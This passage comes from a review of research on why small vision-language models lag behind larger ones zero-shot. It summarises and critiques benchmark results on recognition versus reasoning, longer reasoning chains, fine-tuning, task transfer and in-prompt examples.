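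To measure what the encoder provides, they averaged each picture's patch vectors into one vector and scaled it to length 1. Averaging the six positive pictures gives a centre *P*, and averaging the six negative ones gives a centre *N*. The thirteenth picture, with vector *q*, then follows the rule if

cos(*q*, *P*) > cos(*q*, *N*),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so that a higher value means more similar directions. This needs no training. Vompa and colleagues call its accuracy the linear separability ceiling, but a model can exceed it by using the vectors in a less simple way.

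They tried four arrangements of the pictures and text in the prompt. The table gives each model's best score when answering directly, next to the ceiling for its encoder, in percent:

| Model | OpenWorld: ceiling | OpenWorld: model | HOI: ceiling | HOI: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.6 | 93.2 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.8 | 92.2 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
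| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 86.8 | 93.6 | 72.1 | 80.2 |
| InternVL3 14B | 70.2 | 80.4 | 65.1 | 64.2 |
| InternVL3 78B | 75.6 | 88.4 | 66.1 | 66.5 |

Gemma 3's ceilings hardly differ between sizes, as expected for models that share a frozen encoder. But the 4B model scored 14 and 18 points below its ceiling, while the 27B model scored 5 and 3 points above. The Qwen ceilings are also nearly equal, and the larger Qwen model gained most on HOI. So the loss relative to the ceiling shrinks with size in both families. For InternVL3 it changes little, given margins of error of about 3 to 4 points.

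The order of the images had a large effect. When the thirteenth picture came first, Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 92.2% on OpenWorld to at most 54.8%, close to chance, while the 72B model stayed at about 92%. The encoder output can't explain the drop, since the ceiling was the same in either order. When Vompa and colleagues asked the 7B model to write out the rule and an analysis first, it recovered to about 80%. Gemma 3 4B stayed near 50% in that order even with written reasoning, and the 27B model also did much worse than usual, so a larger backbone doesn't always fix the problem.

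They also tested whether the image vectors held enough information by adding 100 trainable vectors after the pictures in the prompt of Phi-3.5-Vision (4.2 billion parameters). A language model processes each token using only what comes before it, so these vectors cannot change how it processes the pictures. Training them on 500 puzzles raised the model's score on OpenWorld from 59.0% to 94.2%. On HOI, training prompt vectors was not enough, but adjusting the weights in the attention layers of Gemma 3 4B's language model raised its score from 56.5% to 84.2%. Adjusting the encoder's weights too made no significant difference.

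This is strong evidence that small models receive enough visual information on these puzzles but use it badly. However, the rules concern the general content of a picture, which an average over all its patches captures well. The results are much weaker evidence about tiny objects and exact positions, which caused a lot of trouble in GroundingME.

### Measuring recognition and reasoning separately

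*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) uses simple tasks in which a program can do the reasoning perfectly. In the first, the model must add two handwritten numbers shown in an image. In the second, it sees a row of handwritten zeros and ones and must say whether the number of ones is odd (the logical operation XOR). In the third, it must say whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

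They asked the model either for the final answer or only for what was in the image. In the second case, they passed its reading either to a text-only 7B language model, as in Prism, or to a logic circuit that applies the rule exactly. The results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with five digits per number, five binary digits or five objects, were as follows, in percent:

| Task | Whole image read correctly | Answer from circuit | Answer from text-only 7B model | Model answers alone |
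|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 57.8 | 57.8 | 46.2 | 7.0 |
| XOR | 64.5 | 72.8 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Shapes and colours | 73.0 | 90.0 | 55.1 | 62.1 |

(The circuit can be right about an image that the model misread, because, for example, two wrong digits can cancel out in XOR.)

The vision-language model read both numbers correctly in 57.8% of the addition images but gave the right sum in only 7.0%. A text-only model of the same size got most of the sums right from the transcribed numbers, so 7B parameters seem enough for the arithmetic. The vision-language model apparently struggles to read and add in one go, a failure that is hard to classify as seeing or reasoning. On XOR, the text-only model did no better than guessing even though most of the transcriptions were correct. This looks like a pure reasoning failure, but Chen and colleagues had told the model to answer without explanation,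 and it would probably do better if allowed to count the ones in writing.

Chen and colleagues then varied model size from 3B to 32B. Recognition improved on all three tasks, by 13%, 19% and 58%, although it dipped slightly between 3B and 7B. They do not state whether these are relative gains or percentage points. When the models answered alone, the larger ones did better on addition and on shapes and colours but stayed near 50% on XOR. The same happened when the researchers kept the 7B vision-language model and enlarged the text-only reasoner, which gained just 2% on XOR.

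The larger models were better at naming plain digits and shapes, which takes almost no reasoning, and this fits the second view. The gains from a larger text-only reasoner fit the first view on two of the three tasks. The study covers only simple synthetic images, and its scores are not zero-shot because the prompts contained five worked examples. The models of different sizes may also have had different encoders or training data.

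Chen and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with InternVL3.5 8B. Using the model's readings, the circuit added two five-digit numbers correctly 82.6% of the time, but the model itself got only 0.1% right. Its score may be that low because it gave its answers in an unexpected form, as probably happened to Gemma 3 in GroundingME.

Chen and colleagues separated recognition from reasoning in another way, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL 7B. When they trained it on the final answers to an XOR task with rows of three binary digits, it reached 99.8% on new rows of three but only 46.6% on rows of five. When they trained it to name the digits instead, its accuracy at reading five-digit rows rose from 64.5% to 88.4%. The model therefore extended recognition, but not the XOR rule, to longer rows. InternVL3.5 8B had the same difficulty with XOR, but its training on final answers did carry over from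 three shapes to five.

### What longer reasoning recovers

In *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), Baxevanakis and Yang tested two small models on EXAMS-V, a collection of school exam questions that appear as images, including their text and answer options. The validation set has 4,651 questions in 11 languages. In the more elaborate settings, each model wrote several separate solutions, or chains, and the most common answer won. The accuracies were, in percent:

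| Setting | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter only | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| One chain of reasoning | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| 8 chains, up to 1,024 tokens each | 66.4 | 77.8 |
| 8 chains, up to 2,048 tokens each | | 81.5 |
| 16 chains, up to 2,048 tokens each | | 81.6 |

The two models are almost equal when they answer with a single letter. With 8 chains of up to 1,024 tokens, the newer 4B model leads the older 7B by 11.4 points. Reasoning raised the 4B model's score by 24 points, so it could evidently see enough in the image to answer many of the questions it had missed. This fits the first view, though exam questions depend more on knowledge and calculation than on careful looking, and the study includes no large model for comparison.

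Doubling the token limit raised accuracy by 3.7 points, while doubling the number of chains raised it by 0.15. Baxevanakis and Yang explain that the shorter limit cut off valid reasoning before the model could name its answer. With the longer limit, the share of questions with no usable answer from any chain fell from 18.4% to 2.7%, a drop of about 730 questions. The number of correct answers rose by only 171, or 23% of those questions. If accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, guessing among four options would have done about as well, so many of the interrupted solutions would probably have reached a wrong answer.

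Answer format also affected accuracy, but less on the full validation set than in early tests. An early prompt left about 9% of chains without a recognisable answer letter. A standard closing instruction cut this to under 2% and raised accuracy by about 6 points on a development set of 200 questions. On the full set, the same change added 0.8 points for the 7B model.

Baxevanakis and Yang also tried a two-stage version in which the 4B model described the image and then reasoned from the description alone, while a second model scored each step to decide which lines of reasoning to continue. It scored 0.39 points below plain voting and used 8.7 times the compute. They argue that the model can't recover a detail the description leaves out. The difference was a net 17 questions, small enough to be chance, so the result is better evidence that the added steps didn't help than that they hurt. Both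 models come from Qwen, and other families may respond differently to prompts and token limits.

Longer reasoning can lower performance on tasks that involve more looking. Jin and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on 12 kinds of task, using 14 models without special reasoning training. With step-by-step reasoning, average performance rose by 6.1% on mathematics, 4.9% on questions about several images and 2.9% on science. It fell by 4.8% on counting, 4.6% on grounding and 3.3% on questions that need outside knowledge. GroundingME shows a similar split within one task, where thinking mode helped with positions but hurt when the model had to notice a distinguishing detail.

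On logical and algorithmic puzzles, larger models tended to do better with step-by-step reasoning, while smaller ones often did worse. Under the first view, we would expect small models to gain most, because they have the most reasoning to recover. In Ref-Adv they do, but only in versions trained to reason in writing, so a small model may need such training before longer answers help it. Even then, the benefits may be narrow. Jin and colleagues also compared five open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found only modest average gains. They suggest this is because the developers trained the reasoning models mostly on mathematics.

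Jin and colleagues studied why reasoning helps so little with seeing. They cut each written solution into ten equal parts and used GPT-4.1 to mark where the model expressed doubt about its argument or about its reading of the image. Doubts about the argument peaked around the middle, while doubts about the image declined steadily from the start, and the models' attention shifted from the image to their own text. When they hid a crucial part of the image behind a mosaic, the models expressed more doubt but still seldom declined to answer.

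Training can push a model to keep checking the image. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers and for accurately locating the objects it mentions while reasoning. The resulting 4B models matched 27B models on spatial benchmarks and sometimes beat them. Because the reward covers both locating and answering, we can't tell from this result which one had been holding the small model back.

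## Does training on the task close the gap?

If small models do badly zero-shot mainly because they haven't been trained on the task, fine-tuning should bring them level with large ones. If they lack capacity, they should stay behind even after the same training. Several earlier results support the first explanation: EGM's fine-tuned 8B model beat a 235B model that hadn't been fine-tuned on RefCOCO, a short round of fine-tuning greatly improved small models' image classification, and the 8B Qwen3-VL learned to reject false descriptions. But none of those experiments gave a large model the same extra training, and it might have gained just as much.

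### Training both sizes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Multimodal Language Analysis?*, fine-tuned models of 7, 8 and 72 billion parameters on the same data. Their benchmark, MMLA, combines nine existing datasets into 61,016 short clips of people speaking, with transcripts. The clips come from TV series, TED talks, counselling sessions and similar sources. The model sees the video and the transcript and picks a label from a list, for example for the speaker's emotion or intention, or for whether the speaker is being sarcastic. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which works like QLoRA but without compressing the original weights. The accuracies, averaged over the test clips, were, in percent:

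| Model | Size | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 7B | 47.1 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 72B | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| LLaVA-Video | 7B | 43.3 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA-Video | 72B | 51.6 | 68.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 8B | 37.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2 (transcript only) | 7B | 48.5 | 66.2 |

With training, the gap between the two sizes of Qwen2-VL shrank from 5.4 points to 1.6, and the gap for LLaVA-Video shrank from 8.3 to 1.0. MiniCPM-V had the lowest zero-shot score of any vision-language model in the study but ranked second among all the models after training.

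The gap shrank most on clips of counselling clients, where the model must decide whether a client is speaking for changing their behaviour, against it, or neither. Zero-shot, Qwen2-VL scored 31.4% at 7B and 53.9% at 72B. After fine-tuning, the 7B model scored 66.0% and the 72B model 65.5%. On sarcasm, the 72B model led by 6.5 points before training and 7.2 after, but that test has only 138 clips, so a 7.2-point lead is a difference of 10 clips.

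This is good evidence that most of the zero-shot gap on these tasks came from a lack of task-specific training. It is weaker evidence about vision, because a model can do much of the work from the transcript alone. The text-only Qwen2 scored slightly higher than the 7B Qwen2-VL zero-shot and came within 1.5 points of it after fine-tuning. A small model could therefore catch up on MMLA even if its vision were still much worse than a large model's.

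The models may also have converged because the labels limit how high any of them can score. No model averaged 70%, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that current models still understand conversation poorly. But the human annotators often disagreed with each other. On the two emotion datasets, their agreement was 0.43 and 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When labels are that inconsistent, a better model has little room to score higher. On one intention dataset, people scored 85.5%, a 72B Qwen2-VL trained on all the tasks together scored 86.3%, and the 7B model with the same training scored 82.9%.

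Training on all the tasks together is also relevant to Endo and Yeung-Levy's hypothesis that a small backbone can learn only a limited number of skills. The 7B Qwen2-VL averaged 67.3% after this combined training, 0.3 points below its average after training on each task separately. MiniCPM-V lost 1.6 points. However, Zhang and colleagues left out several models that gave irrelevant answers after the combined training, including the 7B LLaVA-Video, whose 72B version is in the results. Some 7B models may therefore learn many tasks together much less well than the reported scores suggest.

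"Small" in this study means 7 or 8 billion parameters. The only evidence on smaller sizes comes from text-only models. A fine-tuned Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 64.0%, about 2 points below the 7B version.

### Effects on other tasks

Fine-tuning for one task would be much more useful if it also improved others. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2026), using 13 of the visual tasks in BLINK, including jigsaws, counting and judging which object is nearer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL at 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one task at a time, then tested each model on all 13. They repeated every run with four random seeds.

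A gain of two points means more on a task where the model already scores 95% than on one where it scores 40%. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore divide the change in accuracy by the room for improvement, and call the result the Perfection Gap Factor (PGF):

PGF = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (ceiling − accuracy before)

In their example, a rise from 90% to 93% with a ceiling of 95% gives 3/5 = 0.6, while a rise from 40% to 50% with the same ceiling gives 10/55 = 0.18. In another example, a fall from 98% to 97% with a ceiling of 99% should give −1, but they print −0.5, the value for the 100% ceiling they used in their experiments.

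To summarise how much training on one task helps the rest, they average the positive PGF scores and multiply by 1 − e^(−*p*/*N*), where *p* is the number of tasks that improved and *N* is the number tested. The multiplier gives more weight to gains spread across many tasks. With 13 tasks, improving one by 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.074 = 0.037, while improving all 13 by 0.1 gives 0.1 × 0.632 = 0.063. They use the negative scores to calculate the harm separately.

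Training on one task helped other tasks more in larger models. In the 32B model, Sachdeva and colleagues found a group of nine tasks in which training on any one improved all the others. The largest such groups in the 3B and 7B models had three or four tasks. Fine-tuning a small model may therefore close the gap on the trained task, while a large model with the same training moves further ahead on other tasks.

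Part of this growth may come from how PGF is calculated. Larger models usually start with higher scores, so the same gain in points gives them a higher PGF. For example, a four-point gain gives a PGF of 0.10 for a model that starts at 60% and 0.16 for one that starts at 75%.

The harm to other tasks showed no consistent trend with model size. If small models had so little capacity that learning a new skill displaced old ones, we would expect the harm to be greater in them. This might still happen in models below 3B parameters, which were not tested.

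The choice of training task mattered at every model size. Training on matching the same part of two similar objects helped other tasks more than average in all three models. Training on matching parts with the same function harmed other tasks more than average, significantly so at 3B and 7B. Rejection training also lowered the 8B Qwen3-VL's scores on other kinds of description.

Training on related tasks can work better than training on the task itself. For each of four target tasks, Sachdeva and colleagues trained the 7B model on a mixture of other tasks that had high PGF scores for the target. This beat direct training on jigsaws and on locating objects. They describe the result as preliminary.

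Transfer to video was small. On questions about films of indoor scenes, the 3B and 7B models had PGFs between −0.09 and 0.14. The best result came from the 3B model trained to count objects in pictures. It closed 14% of its remaining gap on counting objects in video but got worse at recalling the order in which objects appeared.

### Learning to compare shapes

Training on a task that relies on a single skill produced more striking transfer. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models a marked shape in one image and four lettered shapes in another, and asked which of the four matched. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles. Others were squiggles made by fitting a smooth curve through random points.

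On the squiggles, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose with model size, from 29.0% at 2B to 48.4% at 4B and 57.1% at 8B, where guessing would give 25%. But when the researchers compared the vectors for the shapes inside the 2B model's language backbone, instead of using its written answers, they found the right match 74.2% of the time. This figure comes from the best layer, which inflates it slightly. The 2B model's backbone therefore contained much of the information needed for the task, but its written answers didn't reflect it.

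They suggest that the models have learned to answer by naming things. A model can match two stars by naming both and comparing the words. A squiggle has no name, so the model makes up a vague description and often picks the wrong shape. To test this, they taught the 2B model names for the squiggles, without training it on the matching task. Its accuracy rose to 62.8% with random strings of characters, 70.2% with human names such as John and Mary, and 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects. In Gemma 3 4B, random strings worked best, raising accuracy from 30.5% to 65.1%, and human names helped least.

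Training on the matching task itself worked better still. After training on 1,000 pairs of images of squiggles drawn through 30 points, the 2B model scored 98.7% on squiggles it had never seen. Its score fell to 61.4% on much more complicated squiggles, drawn through 100 points. It also got better at matching mazes, which, unlike squiggles, are made of straight lines at right angles. Its score rose from 36.8% to 99.0% on the simplest mazes and from 24.0% to 62.8% on the most complex. The model can't have learned names for shapes it had never seen, so it must have learned something more like visual comparison.

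Shahgir and colleagues then tested the same model on two very different kinds of picture, without further training. In one test it had to match a face across two AI-generated pictures. In the other, which uses photographs, it had to find the same point on two objects of the same type, such as two bicycles. Some of these points have ordinary names, like the pedal, and others, like the joint between the handlebars and the stem, do not. The table puts its scores beside those of the 8B model, which had no extra training (all in percent):

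| Test | 2B, as released | 2B, trained on squiggles | 8B, as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of invented people | 41.1 | 60.4 | 65.7 |
| Points with a name | 36.6 | 52.3 | 53.8 |
| Points without a name | 32.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |

Training on squiggles closed most of the gap to the 8B model on all three tests, although the training data contained no faces or photographs. I find this the most persuasive evidence in this section that the small model lacked training in using the visual information it has.

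Some of the gain may come from learning to read the labels and answer in the right form, because all these tests use the same format, with a marked reference and four letters. When Shahgir and colleagues instead asked an open question about what had changed between two scenes, training raised the average score from a judge model only from 4.5 to 5.1 out of 10. On the bicycle-type test, the 2B model reached 57.4% on named points and 42.2% on unnamed ones without extra training when it wrote out its reasoning. Those scores are higher than its direct answers achieved after training, so on this test, training may mostly have helped the model answer directly using an ability it already had.

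The 8B model did not receive the same training. It might have improved as much, which would have restored the gap, with both models scoring higher.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning takes labelled data and some computing power. A less demanding option is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 5,000 Arabic memes that people had labelled as hateful or not. For each test meme, the prompt included the training memes with the most similar text and image, along with their labels.

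They scored the models by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. It is useful here because only about a third of the test memes are hateful. A model that calls every meme harmless is right 66% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.40. The scores for Qwen3-VL were:

| Size | Zero-shot | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | not reported | 0.663 | 0.684 | 0.671 | 0.739 |
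| 8B | 0.643 | 0.574 | 0.669 | 0.708 | 0.768 |

More examples kept helping the 8B model, while the 2B model peaked at three and then got slightly worse. Going from three examples to five lowered the 2B model's score and raised the 8B model's with all four ways the researchers tried of choosing the examples, though a drop of 0.013 on 1,000 memes could easily be chance on its own. A longer prompt seems to be harder for the smaller model to use. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that worked examples helped their 3B model on spatial questions but did not help a 71-million-parameter one.

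Kmainasi and colleagues also conclude that the larger model gains more from having similar examples instead of random ones, but their tables don't support this. The best score rose by about 0.06 for both models, from 0.648 to 0.708 at 8B and from 0.623 to 0.684 at 2B. The 2B model was also ahead with one and three examples, though the 8B model made better use of a fourth and fifth.

Fine-tuning on 3,500 memes helped both sizes more than examples in the prompt did. The fine-tuned 2B model beat both the 8B model given five examples and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.711 zero-shot. Fine-tuning still left a gap of 0.029 between the two sizes. As with MMLA, the text matters most. A fine-tuned Arabic language model given only the words scored 0.709.

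The main zero-shot error was missing hateful memes. The 8B model caught 32% of them as released, 45% with five examples and 66% after fine-tuning. This large gain suggests that the model partly learned where the annotators draw the line between an offensive joke and hate. A model can't work out exactly where that line is from general ability alone, so a zero-shot test partly measures whether the model's definition happens to match the annotators'.

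### Training a small model to reason in general

Developers can also give a small model broad practice in reasoning, without aiming at any particular test. *Infi-MMR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 3B Qwen2.5-VL, using reinforcement learning in three phases. The model first practised on about 39,000 mathematics problems in text, then on about 39,000 questions with images, including charts, tables and diagrams, each with a written caption. In the last phase it answered the image questions without captions. A correct final answer earned 90% of the reward, and presenting the reasoning in the required format earned the other 10%. The researchers removed training examples that closely resembled test questions.

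The accuracies after each phase were, in percent:

| Model | MATH500 (text only) | MathVerse | MathVision | OlympiadBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, as released | 63.4 | 33.2 | 21.3 | 11.3 | 63.4 |
| After text problems | 68.8 | 40.8 | 23.9 | 19.3 | 62.9 |
| After images with captions | 65.7 | 42.8 | 26.3 | 19.3 | 63.5 |
| After images alone (Infi-MMR-3B) | 65.5 | 43.7 | 27.0 | 21.3 | 67.2 |
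| InternVL2.5 8B, as released | | 39.5 | 19.7 | 8.0 | 64.4 |

The trained 3B model beat the 8B InternVL2.5 without task-specific training on all four tests with images. A comparison within the same model family is more informative, but Liu and colleagues don't include one in their table. In Be My Eyes, Huang and colleagues measured 27.4% on MathVision and 65.1% on MathVista for the released 7B Qwen2.5-VL. The trained 3B model matches it on MathVision and scores slightly higher on MathVista, although the two teams may have prompted the models differently.

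Training on text problems alone produced 7.6 of the 10.5 points gained on MathVerse and 8 of the 10 on OlympiadBench. The model had seen no new images by then, so a lack of reasoning practice must have been holding it back on these tests, as the first view predicts. On MathVista, which covers more general questions about images, the text phase lowered the score slightly, and nearly all the gain came from the final phase, when the model had to rely on the picture. Training with images also made the model somewhat worse at text problems, lowering its MATH500 score by 3.3 points from its peak, or about 16 of the 500 problems.

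The order of the phases also mattered. When Liu and colleagues started with image questions instead of text, the model's answers grew steadily longer, but its scores improved little and sometimes fell. They suggest that the extra length added little meaning, and recommend starting with text to keep training stable.

These gains count as zero-shot because the model was not trained on the tests. A developer could therefore narrow the zero-shot gap in mathematics by giving its small models more of this training before release, though whether to do so is partly a commercial choice.

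### Why developers may accept the gap

Some developers expect customers to fine-tune a small model before using it. In October 2026, Liquid AI, an American company that makes models for phones, laptops and other devices, released its LFM3 family. The six models each have around 2 billion parameters and share one language backbone. They include a vision model and two "decision models" that the company specialised from others in the family. *Introducing LFM3* (2026) calls the family "the ideal starting point in its class for specialized intelligence" and advises customers to fine-tune the models on their own data, which it says takes a single GPU.

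According to the same announcement, larger models still do better on knowledge and on long programming tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the 1.7B text model scored 63.4% and the 9B Qwen3.5 scored 80.4%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, the small model scored 96.7% and the larger one 92.1%. These are text results, but they show where the company accepts being behind. A customer who wants a model to read one type of form can supply the missing knowledge in training, but a model that ignores instructions would be much less useful to them.

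Liquid AI's page for an earlier vision model, *LFM2-VL-3B*, similarly recommends fine-tuning it for narrow uses because it is small. The company still pursues zero-shot performance, however, and claims in its August 2026 announcement, *LFM2.5-VL-3B*, that the newer model competes with vision models twice its size.

Fine-tuning makes sense for a customer with one stable task and some labelled data. The data can be fairly cheap. Kmainasi and colleagues paid about $4,000 to have their 5,000 memes annotated. The customer can also ignore the damage that fine-tuning does to performance on other tasks, because the model won't be used for them. Fine-tuning makes less sense for a household robot or a general assistant on a phone, because nobody knows in advance which questions will come up. Their users get the zero-shot model, which still lags behind larger ones.
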